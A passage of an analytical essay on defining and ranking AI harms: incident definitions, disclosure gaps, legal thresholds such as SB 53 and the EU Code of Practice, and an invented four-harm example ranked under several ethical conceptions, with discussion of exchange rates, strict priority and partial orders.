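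The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, adopted a broader definition in 2024. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Such harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The words "indirectly" and "communities" could cover some societal harms. If harm is plausible but has not yet happened, the OECD calls it a hazard. The loss of expertise at a benefits agency might therefore remain a hazard for years, until somebody could show that it had harmed claimants.

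Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They used language models to code each incident by the type of risk, the party harmed and the organisations that provided or deployed the system. The harmed party can be a person, a group, an organisation, society or nature, so an incident needs no individual victim. But the main analysis includes only incidents linked to a company, and the study does not count private users of AI as deployers. These rules make it easier to include an incident with no identifiable victim than one with no duty-bearer.

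The researchers examined whether companies warn investors about the harms their systems later cause. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed these disclosures both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing.

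Company filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of "social system harms", meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their income and press freedom. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed no risk of this type in its filings before or after the changes.

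Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose what might cost them money. A system failure damages the company directly, and people who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy can sometimes hold it to account. When a harm falls on everyone, no one person can do so. The pattern fits this explanation, although companies may also find damage to democracy too vague to describe as a business risk. The researchers recommend requiring companies to disclose harms to other people even when those harms don't affect profits, or giving public authorities the power to make such harms expensive for companies.

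Even this large collection misses the slowest harms. About two-thirds of its incidents come from an OECD monitor that groups news reports, and a gradual change may never produce a news report about a particular system. A low count of societal harms in such databases is therefore weak evidence that these harms are rare.

### Legal thresholds and official assessments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to plan for catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature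 passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

California's figures imply an exchange rate of about $20 million per casualty, 20 times the rate per death at level 3 of the Delphi rubric. Lost public knowledge has no exchange rate in these laws because no amount of it would meet the threshold. The single-incident rule also excludes most accumulative harm. If voice-cloning fraud cost a million people $2,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would approach $1 billion. Under the Delphi rubric, the losses would be totaled over five years and rated level 4.

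Narrow thresholds are useful in a law that imposes penalties, because companies have to know when it applies. Legislators who set them don't necessarily think smaller or slower harms are unimportant, since other laws may deal with those. It would therefore be a mistake to use these thresholds as a general ranking of how bad AI harms are.

The European Union's rules are broader. Its AI Act recognises systemic risks to "society as a whole", and companies that sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation includes distorting the beliefs of large populations, which would cover part of the damage to public knowledge. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Gradual disempowerment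 could happen without loss of control if every model obeyed its owner while people in general lost their influence. Companies that sign also agree to consider other risks, such as those to democratic processes, but the code sets no number of deaths or dollars at which any of these risks becomes unacceptable.

The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, adopted in 2024, comes closest to covering the harms that other instruments leave out. It is a voluntary procedure for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider how serious and how probable an effect is, how many people it would reach and whether it could be reversed, and they consult people the system may affect. A benefits agency could use it to consider whether its staff will still be able to explain decisions in ten years, even if nobody has yet lost a payment. But HUDERIA doesn't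 specify how to weigh one kind of harm against another, so two careful assessors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether losing that ability is worse than wrongly refusing 20 claims.

An official assessment also may not give anyone the power to correct what it finds. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. They suggest asking of any such document who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. North Carolina's framework tells state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it also states that it creates no enforceable right. In Hohfeld's terms, residents have no claim corresponding to the agencies' duty.

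## Ranking four harms under each conception

The same harms can rank in a different order under each of four conceptions: individual losses, rights, total welfare and control. Ranking four harms under all of them gives a sense of how much the order depends on the choice of conception.

A ranking should pass five tests. It should reflect scale and irreversibility, which the Delphi rubric does only roughly. It should not depend on finding a culprit, because a loss is just as large when nobody is to blame for it. It should state its baseline, because a different baseline can turn a harm into a benefit. It should avoid double counting, so if a man loses his job because of a false arrest, his lost wages should not appear under both policing and unemployment. Finally, it should help a regulator who can't afford every option choose among them, at least by ruling some out.

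### The four harms

The harms and their numbers are invented.

- AI helps a small group carry out an attack that kills 5,000 people, each of whom would have lived another 40 good years.
- A biased system wrongly denies benefits to 100,000 people. The state corrects the mistake after a year, by which time each of them has lost a fifth of a year's welfare.
- A reference site with a billion users declines and never recovers. Each user wastes an extra hour a year, and a wasted hour is a tenth as bad as a lost hour of life.
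- In a country of 4 million people, elections continue, but whoever wins can no longer change what the AI systems running the ministries do. The systems govern well at first. Each year there is a 1% chance that they start to govern badly, and from then on everyone loses 5% of their welfare. Nobody can reverse the arrangement.

For the last case, the chance that the systems have turned bad by year t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over 20 years gives about 1.97 expected years of bad government, each of which removes 4 million × 5% = 200,000 years of good life. The table gives the losses over 20 years, except that each death counts in full when it happens, which increases the attack's loss relative to the others.

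| | People affected | Average loss per person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 5,000 | 40 years | 200,000 years |
| **Denied benefits** | 100,000 | 73 days | 20,000 years |
| **Reference site** | 1 billion | 2 hours | 228,000 years |
| **Voters' control** | 4 million | 36 days | 395,000 years |

### Four rankings

Summed welfare simply follows the last column. Voters' control comes first, then the reference site, the attack and the denied benefits.

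Individual comparison starts from the middle column. In its purest form, it ranks harms by the worst loss that any one person suffers, however many people are affected. The attack then comes first, followed by the denied benefits, voters' control and the site. But *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) points out that, on this view, a million people's broken left legs can't matter more than one person's two broken legs.

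*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a compromise. Each person has a claim against being harmed, and the more she stands to lose, the stronger her claim. Claims compete if nobody can satisfy them all. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We should satisfy the relevant claims with the greatest total strength. Many people's paralysis can therefore outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

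On this view, the attack probably still comes first, because a loss of 73 days is only a two-hundredth of a loss of 40 years. But the voters' 36 days are relevant to the claimants' 73, and there are 40 times as many voters, so voters' control moves up to second. The site comes last, and would even if it had a trillion users.

The compromise can also rank harms in a circle. Enough lost legs may outweigh a death, and enough broken fingers may outweigh those lost legs, but no number of broken fingers outweighs the death. A regulator choosing among the three would then find each option outweighed by another.

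A further difficulty arises if nobody knows in advance who will die. Suppose the attackers could strike anyone in a country of 50 million, and each resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 40 years of life, an expected loss of about a day and a half. If claims depend on expected losses, the attack may rank below the loss of voters' control. Francis rejects this view. In one of his cases, we can save either one man, Ted, or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker's expected loss is tiny, so on this view we should save Ted.

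The usual alternative is to treat a death that will certainly happen to someone as if we knew the victim. But a vaccine that protects 100 million children from a serious disease and gives each a one in a million chance of death will kill about 100 of them. This view therefore seems to forbid the vaccine, even though every child has good reason to want it. Francis concludes that a small risk of death should count as relevant even against a certain death, which would keep the attack ranked first.

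A ranking by rights also puts the attack first, if it gives priority to the right to life. If it merely counted violations, the 100,000 claimants would come before the 5,000 dead. The claimants come second because the state owed them their benefits. Voters' control is harder to place because everyone can still vote and every vote still counts equally, so it is disputed whether anyone's right has been violated. The site comes last, since hardly anyone thinks its users had a right to have strangers keep writing for it. This ranking fails the test of needing no culprit, because if an earthquake had killed the same 5,000 people, nobody would have violated their right to life and the deaths would score zero.

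On the lost-control view, voters' loss of control ranks first because the systems make nearly every public decision and nobody can overrule them. The denied benefits rank second because for a year the claimants couldn't effectively challenge a system that controlled their income. Loss of control is a poor measure of the other two harms. The attackers had complete power over their victims for a few minutes, but the 5,000 deaths are terrible for other reasons. Nobody gained power over the site's users, though someone who values shared goods for their own sake would have a separate reason to rank the site's decline highly.

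| | Individual comparison (Voorhoeve's version) | Rights | Summed welfare over 20 years | Lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1 | 1 | 3 | Not scored |
| **Denied benefits** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Reference site** | 4 | 4 | 2 | Not scored |
| **Voters' control** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

### Changing the assumptions

The welfare ranking is the most sensitive to the numbers. The next table gives losses in thousands of years of good life.

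| | Attack | Denied benefits | Reference site | Voters' control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 years, as above** | 200 | 20 | 228 | 395 |
| **1 year** | 200 | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| **10 years** | 200 | 20 | 114 | 107 |
| **50 years** | 200 | 20 | 571 | 2,179 |
| **20 years, compared with a world without AI** | 160 | 6 | 114 | 296 |
| **20 years, with a 75% chance of regaining control after ten** | 200 | 20 | 228 | 179 |

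Over one year, the loss of voters' control is the least serious of the four harms, but over 50 years it is by far the worst. A regulator that looks only five years ahead will therefore rank this harm low, even if it accepts every number in the example.

The figures so far compare each harm with a world in which nothing went wrong. The comparison could instead be with a world without AI. Suppose that in that world the attackers would still have killed 1,000 people, human caseworkers would have wrongly denied 70,000 claims, the site would have declined half as much, and voters would have had a one in four chance of losing control in some other way. The attack then ranks above the site's decline. If the caseworkers would have wrongly denied 120,000 claims, the biased system would count as a benefit, although each of the 100,000 claimants it wrongly denied would still have a right to her money.

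A 50% chance of regaining control after ten years would reduce the expected loss to 251,000 years, still the largest. This assumes that any bad government would end when voters regained control. At 75%, the loss would rank third. The annual chance of bad government matters just as much. At 0.5% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be about 203,000 years, slightly less than the site's. Nobody could estimate that chance precisely enough to tell the two apart.

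The other rankings change less. Over 50 years, the purest form of individual comparison ranks voters' loss of control above the denied benefits, because the average citizen loses 199 days, but the attack still ranks first. The ranking by rights doesn't depend on the time horizon, and the lost-control view still ranks voters' loss of control first even if people regain it after ten years.

### Institutions as safeguards

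In the example, nobody is worse off while the AI systems govern well. The whole welfare loss comes from a greater chance of bad government later. Courts, newspapers and honest statistics offices may also matter mainly because they limit other harms.

Suppose a country faces ten possible harms, such as a banking fraud or a contaminated medicine. Each has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost 1,000 units of welfare. The expected loss is

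10 × 1% × 1,000 = 100 units a year.

If weaker institutions raise each chance to 1.5%, the expected loss rises to 150 units a year. Over 20 years, the extra 50 units a year add up to 1,000, the same as the loss from one of the ten harms happening once. The argument involves no identified victim or culprit, and nobody could trace any particular fraud to the weaker institutions. This is a welfare version of Yeung's point that rights depend on shared foundations, and it adds a measure of severity that her version lacks.

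The result depends on the size of the increase. If weaker institutions raise each chance only to 1.1%, the extra loss is 200 units over 20 years. Almost nobody has measured such effects for AI, so the argument gives a reason to investigate institutional damage but doesn't show that it should rank first.

One objection is that the argument counts the same losses twice. If a ranking lists the ten harms at their new chance of 1.5%, their total of 150 units a year already includes the 50 due to weaker institutions. Adding those 50 again under institutions gives 200. The ranking can avoid this by listing the harms at their old chance of 1% and the extra 50 under institutions, or by listing all 150 units under the harms.

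Overlapping safeguards cause a similar problem. Suppose both the courts and the press have weakened, and restoring either one would bring the chances back to 1%. Restoring either would save 50 units a year, but restoring both would still save only 50. Similarly, Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the deaths* explains that deaths attributed to different health risk factors don't add up to a meaningful total, because there may be several ways to prevent the same death.

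The other objection is that the argument treats institutions only as means. If software kept all ten chances at 1%, the argument would count the loss of the courts as no harm at all. Anyone who agrees with Taylor that open trials are good in themselves will think this omits part of the harm. They could treat the 1,000 units as a minimum and add a separate entry for the value of the practice itself. That entry should not include the frauds that courts prevent, or those would be counted twice.

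### One scale with stated exchange rates

People who accept more than one conception need some way to combine them. The most direct is to convert everything into one unit, as Switzerland does for national emergencies. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* lists 12 kinds of damage and gives each a value in Swiss francs: 7.4 million for a death, 500,000 for a life-threatening injury, 500 per person for a day without drinking water, and 5 per person for a day without the press.

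The method also puts a price on the loss of public confidence in government. Experts assign the loss to one of eight classes, valued from 27 million to 87 billion francs. The method would value the 5,000 deaths at 37 billion francs, so they would rank below the worst class of lost confidence but above the next, which is valued at 27 billion.

The Swiss method does well on two of the tests. It has an explicit baseline because it counts only damage that would not have happened otherwise, so experts subtract the deaths from dehydration in an ordinary summer from a heatwave's toll. It also has rules against double counting. If a drought cuts off drinking water, the loss counts as a disrupted supply and not as damage to the lake.

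It handles irreversible political damage less well, because no loss of confidence can score more than 87 billion francs, however many generations it lasts. The exchange rates are also partly arbitrary, and the Federal Office for Civil Protection admits that its weights for different supplies, including water and the press, have no scientific basis. But it publishes the rates, so critics can see what to dispute. Anyone who values the worst loss of confidence at less than 37 billion francs should rank the attack above it.

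Khan and Prithula (2026) hope to base such scores on ethics. Their paper, *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, sorts more than 66 types of harm into 11 categories and assesses each category under 11 ethical theories, including utilitarianism and rights-based ethics. A category scores 3 if a theory condemns it directly, 2 if indirectly and 1 if only under certain conditions. Physical or medical harm averages 2.91, social, cultural and political harm 2.73, and financial or occupational harm 1.91.

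The attack fits the first of these categories, the decline of the site and the loss of voters' control fit the second, and the denied benefits fit the third. The scores measure how widely the theories condemn a type of harm, not how much harm occurs, so a sprained ankle and 5,000 deaths both score 2.91 as physical harm. The scores also depend on which theories are included. Without natural law theory and environmental ethics, physical harm and political harm would both score exactly 3.

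The taxonomy has a separate list of victims, which includes democratic norms and shared methods for finding the truth as well as people. It describes in words which victims matter most to each theory. For example, deontology, the ethics of duty, emphasises individuals, while social contract theory emphasises public institutions. However, Khan and Prithula don't say how much weight each theory should get. They treat duration and irreversibility as important, but use them to rank whole categories of harm. They rank damage to infrastructure as less reversible than harm to people's bodies, even though death is permanent and a bridge can be rebuilt. The taxonomy is a useful checklist for finding harms that an assessor might overlook, but it doesn't provide the relative weights needed to compare them on a single scale.

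*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid exchange rates. It ranks harms by severity without estimating how much worse one is than another, and calculates how concentrated the harms in each category are. In a public collection of AI incidents, political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the paper concludes that these need the most urgent attention. Using only a ranking avoids false precision, but concentration doesn't measure quantity, since a category with ten incidents can be as concentrated as one with ten thousand.

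### Strict priority

A ranking could instead give one kind of harm absolute priority. For example, it could count an irreversible loss of voters' control as worse than any amount of wasted time. Such a ranking needs no exchange rate and is simple to apply when outcomes are certain.

Lexical priority works much less well under uncertainty, as Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Almost any new government software has some tiny chance of contributing to a permanent loss of control. If every such chance takes priority, the government can hardly buy any software. If only losses that are certain take priority, the rule never applies, because no loss is ever quite certain.

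A threshold seems more sensible, but whether a choice exceeds it can depend on how decisions are counted. Suppose the rule forbids any decision with more than a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of control. A ministry considers two systems, each with an independent 0.9% chance. It may buy either one. Buying both carries about a 1.8% chance, which breaks the rule if the purchases count as one decision but not if they count as two. A limit on the total risk from all purchases would avoid this problem, but then every system would use up part of a shared allowance, and officials would have to decide which benefits justified using it.

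*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. But for harms as uncertain as those attributed to AI, a very high exchange rate would achieve most of what strict priority is meant to, without the paradox.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

The economist Amartya Sen holds that a ranking can be good without comparing every pair. *Reason and Justice* (Sen 2016) describes a case in which terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill nobody, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. A man called Ashraf can stop only one of these attacks. After thinking as hard as he can, he may conclude that neither is worse and that they are not equally bad. He can still be sure that both are less bad than the destruction of all of Iraq.

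A ranking with such gaps is a partial order. Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. Ashraf has no optimal option but two maximal ones, and he can reasonably choose either. Sen compares Ashraf with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't tell which of two haystacks is better.

We can rank the four invented harms by treating one as worse than another only if it scores worse under every conception that scores both. Over 20 years, this settles two of the six pairs. The attack is worse than the denied benefits, and the loss of voters' control is worse than the decline of the site. A regulator that can prevent only one of the four should therefore prevent either the attack or the loss of control. Two conceptions favour preventing the attack and one favours preventing the loss of control, but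 counting conceptions would be a poor way to decide, because people dispute which ones to include.

Some gaps are temporary. If the regulator learned that the chance of bad government was 5% a year, someone who cares mainly about welfare might have no doubt left. Sen calls such a gap tentative and contrasts it with an assertive gap, which remains after all the reasoning is done.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the usual test for such cases. Suppose neither the attack nor the loss of voters' control seems worse than the other. If they were equally bad, an attack that killed 5,001 people would have to be worse than the loss of control. Yet one more death, terrible as it is, doesn't seem to settle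 the comparison.

Chang argues in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that parity is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Other philosophers think that "worse" is vague, as "bald" is, so it may be indeterminate which harm is worse. Regulators rarely need to settle this dispute, because on either view they have no decisive reason to choose one programme over the other.

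Repeated choices are more of a problem. A regulator might drop a programme that would prevent 5,000 deaths in order to protect voters' control, and later give up that protection for a programme that would prevent only 4,900. Each switch could seem reasonable by itself, but the regulator would end up with a worse programme than it started with. The philosopher John Broome replies that the regulator already rejected the less effective programme when it made the first switch. To avoid the problem, the regulator could record its reasons and change course only if it learned something new.

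### Separate lists with their own thresholds

A government can also list different kinds of harm separately, each with its own threshold for action. The Dutch national risk method has 18 criteria, according to RIVM, the country's public health and environment institute. The method puts deaths under physical safety and violations of the democratic constitutional system under social and political stability. Officials who look at each criterion can see that an event threatens democracy even if it causes no deaths or financial loss.

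Separate lists make a loss of control harder to overlook beside deaths or financial losses. Each list can also use a suitable measure, such as the number of people killed or the share of public decisions that voters can still reverse. But thresholds can imply an exchange rate between harms without stating it, as California's safety law does with its thresholds for casualties and property damage.

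Separate lists can also miss a harm that falls just below every threshold, as the decay of an institution might. And if harms on several lists require action at once, the lists don't determine where to spend a limited budget. Officials can at least use a partial order to rule out the options that are worse under every conception. Published exchange rates can help with the rest, provided that officials check whether different rates change the result.
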